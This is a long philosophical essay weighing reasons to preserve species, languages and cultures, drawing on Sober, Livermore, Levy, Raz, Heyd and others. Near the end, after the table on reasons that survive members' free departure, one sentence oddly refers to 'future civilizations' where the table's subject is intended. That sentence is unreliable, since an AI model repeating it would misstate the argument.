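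Attfield (2011), in *Sober, Environmentalists, Species, and Ignorance*, answers that these are arguments from probability, not ignorance. If one wild plant in 50,000 yields a drug worth a billion dollars, an unstudied plant has an expected value of $20,000, which might justify storing its seeds but not moving a motorway. Sober is right that complete ignorance gives no reason to do anything, but people usually know something about how often species have proved useful. Attfield's reply therefore answers Sober's objection, though how much the argument supports depends on the numbers, and it still gives species only instrumental value.

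Sober himself compares nature with art. According to Oxford University Press's summary of his paper, he sees no need for a radically new ethics, and thinks the comparison could explain how people value natural objects for more than the resources and pleasant experiences they provide. For example, someone who loves a painting would probably not let a museum burn it in exchange for a pill that gave her the same pleasure. The comparison also has some basis in law, since the US Endangered Species Act mentions the "esthetic" value of species, as Hettinger notes in a defence of protecting nature for its beauty.

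The comparison with art fits the value of a species better than the value of variety. A museum that loses one of its ten thousand paintings has lost something valuable, even though 99.99 per cent of the collection remains. But a curator may also prefer a collection in many styles to ten thousand Dutch still lifes, even if each still life is as good as any painting in the mixed collection, and this preference resembles valuing a variety of species. Many species are neither beautiful nor visible without a microscope, so defending all of them on either ground would require a very broad idea of beauty.

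Attfield thinks Sober overlooked another approach that does not require a new ethics, based on Derek Parfit's response to the *non-identity problem*. This problem arises because large policies affect which people are born. If a policy destroys many species, people born later may owe their existence to it, so it is hard to say that it harmed them. Parfit argued that the outcome can still be worse if these people have worse lives than other people would have had in their place. Destroying species could be wrong for this reason even if species and ecosystems do not matter in themselves. This is a good reason to care about future people, but it covers only the species that would make their lives better.

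### Too much variety, and variety of bad things

Katie McShane, whom Baum and Owe quote, doubts that more variety is always better. McShane imagines a world with so many kinds of thing, so different from one another, that it has "hardly any unity, cohesion, or integrity". Baum and Owe reply that too many species can stop an ecosystem from working properly, so the extra variety is bad because of its effects. They argue that one should set such effects aside when judging whether variety is good in itself, and they later imagine a box that maximizes the diversity of whatever people put in it.

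Their reply works if the problem with McShane's world is that its ecosystems collapse. But suppose every organism in it thrives, and the world is just a jumble. Some people would still prefer a world with fewer kinds and a more intelligible order. The philosopher Peter Miller held that nature is valuable for its "richness", which includes both variety and unity. On a view like his, adding new kinds of organisms could make the world better up to a point and then worse, even if they harmed nothing.

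Other critics give examples in which variety itself seems undesirable. Mathieu Bouville points out that if most people are healthy and clever, having more sick and stupid people would increase diversity. He adds that women are a minority of prisoners, so imprisoning more women would make prisons more diverse. Sahotra Sarkar similarly notes that a rich population becomes more diverse if some of its members are poor.

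Baum and Owe answer that the health and wealth examples involve a diversity of *amounts*, while people who value biodiversity care about a diversity of *types*. They compare two conservation projects. The first would leave 2,000 living things in each of two ecosystems, and the second would leave 2,000 in one and 1,000 in the other. The second project produces more diversity in the numbers, but that is not what conservationists want. By Stirling's definition, unequal numbers can even reduce diversity. Baum and Owe admit that the distinction is not always clear, since carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide are different types of molecule that differ in their amount of oxygen. But they think poverty is clearly a matter of amount.

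The distinction deals with poverty better than with sickness, because diseases come in types. If a few people in a healthy population catch malaria, a few others tuberculosis and a few others cholera, the population contains more types of condition than before. Species raise the same problem, because a new human virus would add a kind to the living world just as a new orchid would.

A defender of variety could say that the virus adds some value but does far more harm. Baum and Owe similarly accept that other values may outweigh diversity in the case of the prisons. A defender could instead say that only variety among good things is valuable. That sounds more plausible for diseases, but it requires deciding which species are good before counting them. As the smallpox example showed, this is hard to do without appealing to human interests.

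### Variety of experience

Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, avoids some of these problems by locating the value in the variety of subjective experience. A bat navigating by echoes presumably experiences the world very differently from an elephant, and on this view a world with both sorts of experience is better, other things being equal, than a world with only one. Livermore calls the theory *heteric welfarism*, from the Greek word for "different". Welfarism evaluates outcomes by how well lives go, and Livermore's version considers the variety of experiences as well as the amount of well-being and how fairly it is distributed.

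This variety is a property of the whole collection of experiences, and no animal experiences it. Livermore compares it to equality. If two people are equally well off, an egalitarian may think their equality makes the outcome better even if neither of them feels it. The theory therefore relies on impersonal value. An outcome could be better for one individual and worse for nobody, yet worse overall because experience was less varied.

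Defenders of biodiversity often struggle to explain why variety in nature matters more than variety in a sweet shop. Heteric welfarism's answer is that sweets have no experiences. This answer also excludes the smallpox virus, but it excludes all plants, fungi and bacteria too, assuming they feel nothing. The theory gives people no reason to save Chapman's rhododendron or the tidal shore beggar's-tick unless these plants add to the variety of some animal's experience. Someone who thinks it worse to fell the last tree of a species than an equally beautiful common tree would need another explanation.

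Many animals would also count for little. If snails have experiences at all, George's may have been much like those of other Hawaiian tree snails, in which case his species added almost nothing. But the theory could give people reason to protect two populations of the same species that live in different ways. *Animal cultures matter for conservation, but also to animals* describes a related argument, that biodiversity should include behaviour that animals learn from one another.

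The theory gives no particular weight to the past. Livermore accepts that it need not favour the species that exist now, or those that would have existed without human interference, and that it could support creating new ones. Someone who agrees with Rolston would think the theory leaves out the main reason for preserving species.

Heteric welfarism also has implications for animals' suffering. Livermore imagines people feeding predators a vegetarian diet, entertaining them with toys that resemble prey, and using contraceptives to control the numbers of their former prey. This might prevent a great deal of pain, but it might also make wild animals' lives more alike, which is a loss according to the theory. Many people would hesitate to leave animals in pain for the sake of variety, particularly if some of that variety is in how they suffer. Livermore allows that the theory could treat bad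 experiences in more than one way.

In another case, there is only enough medicine to save either a small group of people with a rare way of life or the same number of people from a large, uniform population. The value of variety is a reason to save the small group, but everybody's life seems to deserve equal consideration. Livermore suggests that equal consideration may outweigh the value of variety here. If so, the variety of experience has value, but acting on that value is sometimes wrong.

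### Evidence from surveys

Morrow's argument about the burden of proof assumes that many people value biodiversity for itself. Morrow bases this on conversations, official documents and survey data on conservation biologists. Surveys of the public give it some support, but their questions tend to be about something slightly different.

*Free word association analysis of German laypeople's perception of biodiversity* reports a 2021 German survey in which 73 per cent of respondents said that conserving biodiversity was important to them. They may have valued it because it is useful rather than for its own sake. Some may also have misunderstood the question, since a 2019 survey found that only 45 per cent of Germans knew the term "biodiversity", understood what it meant and could name at least one of its components, such as the diversity of species.

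*Balancing landscape values and tourism choices* gives more direct evidence about intrinsic value. In the study, 572 locals, tourists and other visitors marked places on a map according to the values they saw there. Intrinsic values made up 52.9 per cent of the 3,137 marks and 77.4 per cent of the values people described in their own words. But these were values of landscapes, and a person can value a bare mountain for itself without caring how many species live on it.

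*Recognition of intrinsic values of sentient beings* (Lan, Sinhababu and Carrasco, 2022) tested a version of Routley's last man thought experiment on 1,508 people in Singapore, chosen to match the population in age, gender, race, income and region. Participants first rated, from one to seven, their agreement with statements such as "Sentient organisms are valuable in themselves, independent of anything else." They also rated similar statements about non-sentient organisms and nature as a whole, and statements about people's relationships with each of these, such as finding spirituality in nature.

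Participants then read about the last survivor of a world war, who sets a device to destroy all living things in 1,000 months and soon dies. The two versions of the story differed in whether humans still depended on nature before the war. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the survivor's action was morally wrong. The best predictor of their answers was how strongly they believed that sentient beings have intrinsic value.

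This suggests that concern for individual animals strongly influences reactions to the last man. However, the evidence is only a correlation, and it doesn't show that the participants were indifferent to variety, since none of the statements mentioned it. To isolate the effect of variety, a survey would have to describe two worlds with equally numerous, happy and beautiful animals, but more species in one.

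*Exploring the formation of public acceptability of biodiversity offsetting in Finland* reports a survey of 1,993 people that is less directly relevant to the question. In *biodiversity offsetting*, a developer who damages nature in one place makes up for it by improving nature elsewhere, and 67 per cent found this at least "quite acceptable". Someone who cares about the total variety of species can accept such exchanges more easily than someone who cares about a particular forest. But only 15 per cent had heard of offsetting and knew what it meant, so most of the others were probably reacting to a brief description.

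People's behaviour is some evidence that they do not value the sheer number of kinds. *What is the value of a species?*, a post on an online forum, points out that many people are willing to eradicate mosquitoes that carry disease, and that laboratories breed strains of rat for research and then kill them off. The willingness to eradicate mosquitoes shows only that people value human lives more. The treatment of rats may show only that people care about disparity, since laboratory strains are very alike. But if people valued variety whatever its source, they would probably be pleased when breeders produce a strikingly new kind of animal, and few seem to think that this makes the world better.

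## Reasons for saving languages and cultures

Boa Senior, who died in 2010, was the last speaker of Aka-Bo, a language of the Andaman Islands in the Bay of Bengal. She had lived through British colonial rule, the Japanese occupation of 1942 and the tsunami of 2004. After her parents died, she had nobody to speak Aka-Bo with for thirty or forty years, and she learned an Andamanese form of Hindi to talk to other people. The philosopher Rebecca Roache opens her essay *The death of languages* (Aeon, 2017) with this story and asks why people find the death of a language tragic. Roache points out that much of the sadness is about colonial violence, loneliness and the loss of one's family, which are bad whether or not a language dies too.

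Such losses are likely to become common. The 2026 edition of Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, lists 7,170 living languages. Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* (2026) gives a total of 7,159, of which 3,193 (44 per cent) are endangered and 3,479 are stable. Governments, schools and the media use the other 487. A language becomes endangered when its users start passing on a more dominant language to their children instead. Many endangered languages have fewer than 1,000 speakers left, according to Hot Air's *What Happens When We Lose a Language?* (2026).

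The number of languages in the world depends on where one language stops and the next begins. *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them* (Davis, 2026) gives the example of Romansh, the main language of about 40,000 people in Switzerland. It has five dialects, and people from different valleys cannot always understand one another, so they often switch to Swiss German. Ethnologue nevertheless treats the largest dialect, Sursilvan, as part of Romansh. Testing whether speakers understand each other does not settle such cases, because one speaker may understand two others who cannot understand each other. If dialects like Sursilvan were counted as separate languages, the total might be well above 7,000.

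### Knowledge

Samuel Johnson said in 1773 that he was always sorry when a language was lost, "because languages are the pedigree of nations". He meant that similarities between languages can show which peoples share ancestors, even where nobody left written records.

Linguists also want to know what human languages can be like. In some languages, the grammar of a statement always shows whether the speaker saw it happen, heard it from someone or worked it out. Davis suggests that if only one language had ever existed, there would be plenty of theories about why no other kind was possible. *Why should we care if a language goes extinct?*, a student essay published by Trinity College, Cambridge, adds that learning what is impossible in a language may help explain how the brain processes information.

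Speakers of small languages also know things about their surroundings that scientists do not. Davis quotes the journalist Judith Thurman, who reports that the Hanunóo, a farming people in the Philippines, have forty expressions for types of soil, and that forest healers in Southeast Asia have identified medicinal properties in some 6,500 species. In the 1950s, researchers studying folk remedies made from the rosy periwinkle isolated vinblastine, which doctors now use to treat Hodgkin's disease.

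But the periwinkle would have worked whatever language the healers spoke, and they could have described it in another language. Folk knowledge can also be wrong. The critic Nikhil Krishnan, whom Davis also quotes, notes that the everyday category of "fish" used to include whales, and that zoologists improved on it. A dialect from a well-travelled part of Europe is unlikely to contain botanical knowledge that scientists have missed.

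Davis thinks the linguists' argument is strong but limited. It gives people a reason to record a language carefully, which costs far less than keeping a community of speakers going. It also favours languages with unusual features over the languages that matter most to their speakers.

A more ambitious argument is that each language carries its own view of the world. The linguist Suzanne Romaine gives an example from Hawaiian. An old compound for sulphur, *kūkae pele*, means "Pele's excrement" and connects the mineral with the goddess of the volcano. The borrowed word *sulufura* lacks this connection. Davis asks whether this amounts to a different view of the world, or to a colourful myth that one could tell just as well in English.

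Experiments have found that language affects thought, but usually only a little. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue. In one experiment, people had to choose which of two blue squares matched a third. Russian speakers were on average 124 milliseconds faster when the two squares had different names in Russian, and English speakers showed no such effect. Davis finds it hard to believe that differences this small could justify the enormous work of preserving a language. However, reaction times may be the wrong measure. A habit of thinking of a volcano as a relative might matter a great deal to how someone lives without affecting how fast they match squares. Davis accepts that nobody has defined "world view" well enough to test the larger claim.

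### Beauty and expressive range

The Common Reader's *The Conquering Tongue* recommends giving up the argument about world views and defending languages for their aesthetic and cognitive value instead. One version of this defence treats a language as a great work made by many generations, like a cathedral. Davis finds this appealing but asks whether anyone should then mourn the English of Chaucer's time, which was also a treasure and was as different from any living language as many of the languages activists are trying to save.

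Few people regret the loss of Chaucer's English, perhaps because it turned into modern English in steps so small that children could always talk to their grandparents, whereas Yamana died out without turning into another language. This explanation is reasonable, but it depends on continuity rather than beauty. If beauty were all that mattered, it would be just as bad for a beautiful language to change beyond recognition as for its speakers to abandon it.

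A language's poems, songs and rites are a further reason to keep it. Davis observes that how strong this reason is depends on how well they translate. A story may lose little in translation, while a poem that relies on the sounds of its words may lose nearly everything.

Nowak (2015), in *Multiculturalism, Autonomy, and Language Preservation*, argues that people who share a language can perform and recognize types of action that outsiders cannot. Making a pun is a simple example, and greeting an elder with a form of address that no other language has may be another. When the last speaker dies, these actions become impossible. But people who move from a language with 300 speakers to Spanish gain many new things to say and read, and many more people to talk to. They may well end up with more options, so what they lose has to matter for some reason other than the number of options.

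Lehmann (2006), in *The value of a language*, argues that every language has intrinsic value. People need language to communicate and to understand the world, and would be less human without it. Since language exists only as particular languages, each one inherits, in principle, the value of language in general. Lehmann notes the complication that whole communities can switch languages. This is a serious problem for the argument, because a community that switches to Spanish is as fully human as before. The value of language in general therefore gives people a reason to have some language, but not to preserve all 7,170 languages.

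### Identity and sentiment

Sapiens' *Why Are Languages Worth Preserving?* describes a linguist's meeting with Ariep, the last speaker of Naati, on a beach in Vanuatu. The two greeted each other in the local creole. When Ariep learned that the visitor was a linguist, he said excitedly that he spoke Naati. He did not need Naati for the conversation, but it clearly mattered to him that he could speak it.

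Davis thinks that if a community feels that its language is a large part of its identity, that feeling deserves respect and may be reason enough for outsiders to help. Lehmann argues that we should respect what other people value because we depend on them to respect what we value. Saving a language may also have practical benefits. Some studies have found less suicide, substance abuse and unemployment among members of disadvantaged communities who study and use their traditional language, though Davis warns that this may be because people who are already doing well are keener to study.

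Roache considers the common complaint that concern for minority languages is merely sentimental, which raises the question of how much outsiders should be willing to pay to preserve them. Roache compares these languages to an eraser that the philosopher G. A. Cohen had owned for 46 years and would have hated to lose. Destroying it deliberately would have been cruel, but Cohen could not have expected society to spend much on preserving it.

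Unlike the eraser, a language may have thousands of people attached to it, and they can use it only with one another, so each person who stops speaking it makes it less useful to the rest. Majorities also expect the state to support their own attachments. Many French people, for example, would like their children to say the officially approved *courriel* instead of "e-mail", although everyone understands "e-mail". If the state can reasonably promote French for such reasons, it is hard to see why it should dismiss the same reasons when Breton speakers give them.

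Roache does not think sentimentality is always a fault. In a passage from the essay, quoted in the blog post *Losing* (2017), she argues that without sentimentality it would be hard to explain why it is better to save the endangered Lencan languages of Central America than to support Volapük, which a German priest constructed in the nineteenth century, or Klingon, from *Star Trek*. Scientific interest alone would not explain this, or why saving a living language is better than inventing a new one.

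According to Davis, the philosopher Neil Levy argued in 2001 that people value languages only if they are "the product of a certain kind of history", because nobody has strong feelings about preserving invented ones. Davis is not so sure. Esperanto is about 140 years old, and it has native speakers, a literature and a distinctive culture. American Sign Language was largely the invention of particular people, yet one might regret its disappearance even if nobody were deaf any longer. These examples suggest that people value languages with a history of use by a community, whether or not somebody invented them.

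Sentiment and history are usually reasons to save the same languages, but not always. If a language has a thousand years of history but nobody cares about it, including its few remaining speakers, its history may still be a reason to save it even though sentiment is not. The preference for old languages may also be partly a bias. Lehmann mentions the finding that people value a thing more when they lose it than when they gain it, which could make losing a language seem worse than failing to create one. Asterisk's *Language Birth* argues that people underrate the many languages that hobbyists now construct, and that these may have a humanistic value similar to that of dying languages.

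Keeping a language in daily use takes a lot of work. Parents have to speak it at home, schools have to train teachers, and children have to give it many hours they could spend on something else. It can also cause quarrels. When a standard form of Romansh based largely on the Sursilvan dialect appeared in 1982, speakers of the smaller dialects were hostile to it. *Protecting endangered languages feels right, but does it really help people?*, a linguist's article in The Conversation, suggests that people should perhaps think less about languages in themselves and more about the lives of their speakers.

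### Past injustice

Many languages are endangered because governments tried to get rid of them. The English suppressed Irish and Welsh, the United States suppressed Native American languages, and Turkey suppressed Kurdish. Davis regards this as the clearest case for helping speakers and does not see how any decent person could side with the oppressors.

This argument does not require a language to have value in itself. If a thief steals a worthless ring, the owner can still demand it back. Similarly, if a government punished children for speaking their parents' language, it may owe their descendants help with learning it. But the debt is to the descendants, some of whom may prefer land, money or better schools. Heyd thinks policies that support threatened cultures usually come from guilt about past wrongs rather than an ideal of diversity. If so, these policies are not good evidence that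 people value diversity for its own sake.

Krishnan argues that even an unjust process can produce something worthwhile. French officials turned peasants who spoke Occitan, Breton or Basque into French speakers, often by humiliating them. Afterwards a farmer from Brittany and a lawyer from Provence could read the same newspaper and serve on the same jury. This benefit is real, but people could have gained it by learning French without forgetting their own languages. The linguist David Crystal recommends that members of minorities learn the dominant language as well as their own, which would provide most of the benefit with less harm.

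### Speakers who choose another language

In a short 1992 article, *Another View of Endangered Languages*, the linguist Peter Ladefoged questioned his colleagues' campaign for endangered languages. He described a man in Kenya who spoke Dahalo, a rapidly dying language. When Ladefoged asked whether his teenage sons spoke it too, the man said they could understand it but spoke only Swahili. He smiled and did not seem to regret this, because he was proud that his sons had been to school and knew things that he did not. Ladefoged questioned whether he himself was in a position to say that the man was wrong.

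Nancy Dorian, who had studied the decline of Gaelic in the fishing villages of East Sutherland, Scotland, replied in the same journal the following year. She argued that people often give up a language because others look down on those who speak it, and that we can't infer from a father's pride how his grandchildren will feel. Later generations, who no longer suffer the stigma, often wish someone had passed the language on to them.

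Ladefoged and Dorian could both be right, since the father may have chosen well for his sons and still left his grandchildren with something to regret. Lehmann describes the kind of choice he faced. Parents may want their children to succeed at work, which requires the dominant language, and to belong to the community they come from, which requires the traditional one. If they care more about success, they may neglect the traditional language, and Lehmann does not call this irrational. But many children grow up speaking two languages, so parents who think they have to choose may be mistaken.

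A language can also disappear because its speakers fail to coordinate. Suppose every family in a village would like the language to survive, but each sees the others switching and decides there is no point in holding out alone. The language will disappear even though nobody wanted it to. Outsiders could help the villagers get what they want by paying for a school or a radio station.

Crystal goes further and thinks outsiders should sometimes try to change people's minds. He notes that the descendants of people who give up a language will not be able to choose it, and compares informing a community about language loss to teaching it about pest control. The comparison is not quite fair, because nearly everyone wants fewer pests, while the community and the linguist may disagree about the value of keeping the language. The sociologist Abram de Swaan has accused linguists of "linguistic sentimentalism"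 and of urging minorities to keep their languages even against their will. Lehmann concedes that many linguists have a romantic attitude to the exotic, but complains that de Swaan never mentions the brutal suppression of minority languages.

Later generations do not always regret losing a language. Six of Davis's eight great-grandparents were native speakers of Yiddish, but he doesn't regret never being taught it. He learned Hebrew at a Jewish school and still enjoys knowing it. Heyd makes a related point about the Yiddish newspapers of American immigrants. The newspapers benefited the first generation, but if there had been none by the time the children were old enough to read them, the children would have become readers of English with no interest in Yiddish. It is therefore hard to say that the children needed them.

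### The assimilation machine

A language is only part of a culture. In 2002 Levy used a thought experiment called the assimilation machine to ask whether cultures have value of their own. The machine painlessly turns willing members of a minority culture into members of the majority. In the examples that Baum and Owe report, Inuit or Aboriginal Australians come out as English-speaking Western liberals. They may be better off, because they gain the advantages of belonging to the dominant culture, but once all of them have gone through, the minority culture no longer exists.

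Levy concludes that the value of cultural variety cannot explain why this still seems bad, because losing one culture among many hardly reduces the variety, as Sober argued about species. The feeling that it is bad seems too strong for so small a loss.

Losing one of the world's 7,170 languages reduces their number by only 0.014 per cent. By Stirling's measure of diversity, the loss is usually much smaller, because the measure takes account of how many people speak each language, and a language with 1,000 speakers accounts for about one eight-millionth of the world's population. Even losing every endangered language might barely change the result, because if they average 25,000 speakers each, only about one person in a hundred speaks any of them. As with species, justifying alarm at the loss of variety requires a different measure, in this case one that does not give more weight to languages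 with more speakers.

Changing the story so that a new culture replaces the old one, as the voles replaced the island's mice, makes Levy's point without relying on numbers. Suppose a second machine turns as many willing Western liberals into members of a newly designed culture, which differs from all others exactly as much as Inuit culture did. Many people would probably still think that something had been lost, and that must be Inuit culture itself.

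Another possible explanation for the feeling is that the machine harms the people who use it. It replaces a person's language, values and habits, and perhaps much of what she cares about in her own past, so some people would say that she becomes a different person. If so, her consent does not settle whether the change was acceptable, since she may not have understood that she was agreeing to something like her own death. We can remove this possible harm by imagining that the culture ends gradually over four generations, as each set of parents raises their children a little differently and no one is transformed.

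Another possibility is that the minority's disadvantage makes the choice seem unfree. If the Inuit enter the machine only because their neighbours treat them badly, their neighbours should treat them better. The sense of loss may well be weaker if the minority is rich and respected, and its members just come to prefer the majority's way of life. This suggests that part of the reaction to Levy's case is a reaction to injustice.

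Levy's earlier view of languages could explain any of the feeling that remains after both changes. The culture came from a particular history that nobody can repeat. As with species, however, a long history does not show that a thing is good. People who regret the end of Inuit culture may not regret the end of an equally old culture that consisted mainly of feuding.

### For whom is the world richer?

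In 1998, the Dutch philosopher Albert Musschenga defended the intrinsic value of minority cultures. Dutch policy had come to focus on getting members of minorities into work and the wider society, and he worried that this left out the value of their cultures. Heyd reports his view that cultures contribute to the richness of human life, and that they can have beauty, elegance, simplicity and uniqueness even when they are losing out to other cultures. Musschenga concluded that the dominant group in the Netherlands should preserve minority cultures that are clearly different from its own and have considerable intrinsic value.

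This argument requires a culture to be both good and different, so it concerns particular cultures as well as variety. But if only some cultures have considerable intrinsic value, somebody has to decide which ones do. The majority would probably decide, and might favour cultures with attractive music and clothes over those whose merits are harder for outsiders to see. They might also overlook harm to some of a culture's members. Krishnan notes that languages can preserve forms of address that perpetuate caste distinctions, which a defender of minority cultures may not want to keep.

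Daniel Weinstock and Brian Barry, two political philosophers whom Heyd discusses, reject the idea that a world with more cultures is better in itself. They ask for whom it is richer. A culture on a remote island may enrich the lives of the islanders and of the few people who visit or read about it, but it does nothing for a farmer in Bolivia who never hears of it. On this view, a culture adds no richness to the world beyond what it does for the people it affects.

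Heyd adds that it makes little sense to compare two unrelated societies and say that the more diverse one is better. Different people live in them, and they would disagree about which options are worth having. Someone in a society with one religion and forty styles of music might not envy a society with forty religions and one style of music.

Weinstock and Barry's question challenges Musschenga's argument because it is unclear whose life he means by "human life". If he means the lives of particular people, his argument depends on how many of them benefit. If he means human life as a whole, he needs impersonal value, which Weinstock and Barry do not accept. But their question is based on a person-affecting view, so it does not refute impersonal value. Livermore holds that the variety of experience is a reason to protect an endangered way of life even if the Bolivian farmer never hears of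 it.

Weinstock and Barry have to approve of the assimilation machine if it benefits everyone who enters it and harms nobody else. They can add that real cases are never like this, because the people left behind, the neighbours and the grandchildren have something at stake. They may be right, and it would be hard to find a real case in which anyone regretted a loss that affected nobody.

### What a culture does for members and neighbours

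Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, values cultures for what they make possible in individual lives. To be *autonomous*, in Raz's sense, people must shape their own lives by choosing among worthwhile options that really differ from one another. Being a doctor, a monk or a wife is an option only because a society has practices that give these roles their meaning. People therefore need to belong to a culture to choose well, and if the members of a society come from several cultures, the state should protect their membership of each.

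According to Heyd, Raz sees no reason to preserve a "fossilized" culture that can no longer serve its members. He also does not value variety for its own sake. A person needs a variety of options within her own culture, but most options in other cultures are not real possibilities for her.

Kenan Malik objects to Raz's remark that it is in everyone's interest to be fully integrated in a cultural group. Reason's *Either People Have Rights or They Have Uniforms* quotes him asking whether a Muslim woman who rejects sharia law is failing to integrate, and whether Galileo would have challenged the Church if he had been fully integrated into his culture. Raz could reply that Galileo couldn't have challenged anything without a culture that had universities and telescopes. But this reply shows only that people need a rich culture, not that they should fit into it comfortably.

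People also need only some culture, and Raz's argument does not obviously give them a reason to keep the one they have. An adult who grew up speaking Yiddish in Poland cannot easily adopt another culture at fifty, so she has a strong claim to the institutions she depends on. Her grandchildren in New York can get what Raz thinks they need from American culture. His argument therefore supports protecting a culture while the people it formed are alive, and for a generation after that if parents want to raise their children in it, but it gives no one a reason to make the culture last forever.

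The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh thinks that a culture can also benefit people who do not belong to it. No culture expresses the whole range of human values and abilities, so someone who knows another culture can see what her own leaves out, even if she would never join the other one. For example, a visitor from a country where old people live alone may start to question this custom after staying in a place where three generations share a house. Parekh expects such encounters to make people less dogmatic. In *Endangered Languages*, the philosopher Marcelo Dascal adds that people benefit in this way only if they are willing to consider that another way of life might be better than their own. Those who assume that they represent reason and progress will find only "museum" value in it.

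Baum and Owe point out that Parekh's reasons are instrumental, since they concern how knowing other cultures can improve people's lives. His argument also depends on contact, because a culture that no outsider ever meets cannot make anyone less dogmatic. Nobody can get to know thousands of cultures well, and most people would probably learn more from ten very different cultures than from a thousand similar ones.

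Outsiders can still get some of this benefit after a culture has died out. People still learn from the ancient Greeks, and Heyd thinks Parekh's argument has the advantage of extending beyond living cultures. But living people can answer questions and tell visitors when they have misunderstood. Parekh's argument also raises a question of fairness, because outsiders gain a new perspective while members do the work of keeping the culture going.

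### After everyone has freely left

Levy's machine and Ladefoged's conversation both concern people who choose to leave a language or culture. Some reasons for preserving it no longer apply when they make that choice. The table covers the case where every member has left without being pressured and none wants to return.

| Reason | Does it still apply? |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes, but mainly as a reason to make good records |
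| Beauty and expressive range | Yes, if anyone can still appreciate them, or if beauty matters without an audience |
| Identity | No, unless later generations want the identity back |
| Past injustice | No, because free departure leaves nothing to repair |
| Raz's condition of autonomy | No, because the former members now have another culture |
| Parekh's outside perspective | Yes, for outsiders, though records may provide part of it |
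| Musschenga's richness of human life | Yes, if richness need not benefit anyone in particular |
| Levy's particular history | Yes |
| Variety | Yes, but one culture usually adds little |

The reasons that do not apply to future civilizations matter most in practice. Davis says that efforts to save a language almost never succeed unless its community wants to keep it, and Heyd thinks it is difficult to justify saving a culture whose members have lost interest in it. The remaining reasons concern benefits to outsiders or to nobody in particular.

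These remaining reasons can justify regret and paying a linguist to record the last speakers. They could also justify offering people money or other help to carry on their culture, if they can comfortably refuse. They could hardly justify making anyone stay in it. If children had to grow up in a culture their parents wanted to leave, so that scholars could study it or the world could be more varied, they would have a serious complaint.

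People rarely leave a language or culture as freely as they do in the table, and usually some stay. When most families in a village switch to Swahili, the few old people who do not may, like Boa Senior, have nobody to talk to. Their interests are a strong reason to help them for as long as they live, even if the language has no value of its own.

Heyd includes the interests of past members among the reasons people give for preserving cultures, since earlier generations often hoped their way of life would continue. If ignoring the wishes of the dead can wrong them, then abandoning their way of life may wrong them even when it suits every living person. Yet most people think a parent's wish for a child to take over the family farm gives the child some reason to consider it but no duty to obey. The wishes of more distant ancestors, who could not have known what choices their descendants would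 face, seem unlikely to count for more.

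## How far species and cultures are alike

People often defend cultural diversity by comparing it with the diversity of species. Article 1 of the Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity (UNESCO, 2001), which member states adopted unanimously, says that "cultural diversity is as necessary for humankind as biodiversity is for nature". UNESCO's reason is that cultural diversity is a source of exchange, innovation and creativity, so the comparison is about what diversity does rather than its value as an end.

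The practical benefits of diversity are open to doubt for both species and cultures. Ecologists once thought that nature needed biodiversity for stability, but Sahotra Sarkar's *Diversity* (2010) recounts how the early evidence for this weakened, while theoretical models suggested that complex communities were less stable than simple ones. The question was still unresolved when Sarkar wrote. Some authors argue that having many languages and ways of life gives humanity more knowledge for dealing with unexpected problems. Sarkar finds this plausible but thinks its defenders have offered few detailed cases.

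Exchange can also reduce the diversity it depends on. Heyd quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought that mixing nationalities benefits humanity much as crossing breeds can improve animals. Mill was confident that enough examples of each original type would survive. This seems less certain now that so many of the world's languages are endangered.

Some people link biological and cultural diversity because they occur in the same places. Species and languages are both most numerous towards the tropics, and the technology that opens up remote forests threatens both. But as Sarkar points out, this overlap does not give people a separate reason to value cultures. If a community's way of farming keeps a forest rich in species, protecting the community is a means of protecting the forest.

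### Which differences count

Heyd finds the comparison between species and cultures tempting but thinks it fails in several places. He begins by arguing that nobody can say which of two collections is more diverse without first deciding which differences matter. In his example, one supermarket sells ten kinds of soup in a single brand, and another sells four kinds in five brands each. The first has more kinds of soup, but the second has twice as many products.

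Heyd concludes that arguments from diversity are circular. People recommend a habitat or a society because it is diverse, but when they call it diverse, they have already assumed that its particular kind of richness is good.

Sarkar accepts the premise but draws a less sceptical conclusion. American law on endangered species counts species, while The Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity, counts types of habitat. Sarkar thinks the choice of what to count depends on what a society considers worth protecting, but isn't arbitrary, because people can argue about it as they argue about ethics or politics. Once they have chosen, they can use facts to settle much of what remains. Suppose a charity can afford two of three plots of land. Plots A and B have 50 species each but share 45 of them, and plot C has only 20, all found nowhere else. To save as many species as possible, the charity should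 buy C and either A or B, which protects 70 species, rather than A and B, which protects 55.

The charge of circularity also confuses the judgement that a certain difference counts with the judgement that it is good to have more things that differ in that way. A shopper can agree that tomato and lentil are different kinds of soup without caring how many kinds the shop sells. People who object to inequality also have to decide whether to measure income or wealth, but this doesn't make their objection circular. Some comparisons don't depend on which differences we count. A world that loses the pupfish and gains nothing cannot have more species, or more families of fish, than before.

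Livermore's theory about the variety of experience needs some measure of how far apart two experiences are. Livermore thinks it fairly uncontroversial that two American undergraduates have more similar experiences than either has to a Sumerian farmer of 2500 BCE, and that a horse's experience is closer to a cat's than to an octopus's. But it is much less clear whether the experiences of the student and the farmer are further apart than those of the horse and the cat.

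Measures of variety that suit species may not suit cultures. One example is time since separation, on which the tuatara scored so highly. Cultures constantly borrow from one another, so the date at which two languages separated can be a poor guide to how different they are now. English, for instance, took a large part of its vocabulary from French without descending from it.

### Awe and respect

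People call both species and cultures part of our "heritage", but Heyd thinks the word covers two attitudes. One is *awe* at what nature produced over an immense time without us, which may be a reason not to interfere with it. The other is *respect* for the effort and hopes of earlier people, which may be a reason to keep what they made.

Heyd argues that neither awe at what is independent of humanity nor respect for effort applies to both species and languages. Awe does not apply to languages, because people made them, and we may destroy our own creations or let them die. Respect for effort does not apply to species, because evolution makes no effort. Heyd gave the same reply to Dworkin's idea of nature's investment.

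The claim about our own creations does not apply to inherited languages. Cristina Calderón did not create Yamana, and no living person created Spanish. Even if a painter may burn her own painting, a curator may not burn one by a long-dead artist. If people may let an inherited language die, it must be for some other reason, such as the burden of keeping it.

It is also unclear why awe should be limited to nature, since many people feel it in front of cathedrals. If awe is a response to age, scale or intricacy, a language can deserve it too. Heyd could argue that there is a special kind of awe for things that owe nothing to human beings. But he writes that the distinction between natural and artificial things seems to make no moral difference. If that is right, it is hard to see why this special awe should matter more than the ordinary kind.

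### Valuing long, unplanned development

A third attitude, valuing something because it developed over a long time without a plan, might apply to both species and languages. Latin turned into French over many centuries through the choices of speakers who mostly just wanted to be understood, and none of them planned the new language. The history of a species is also long and unplanned.

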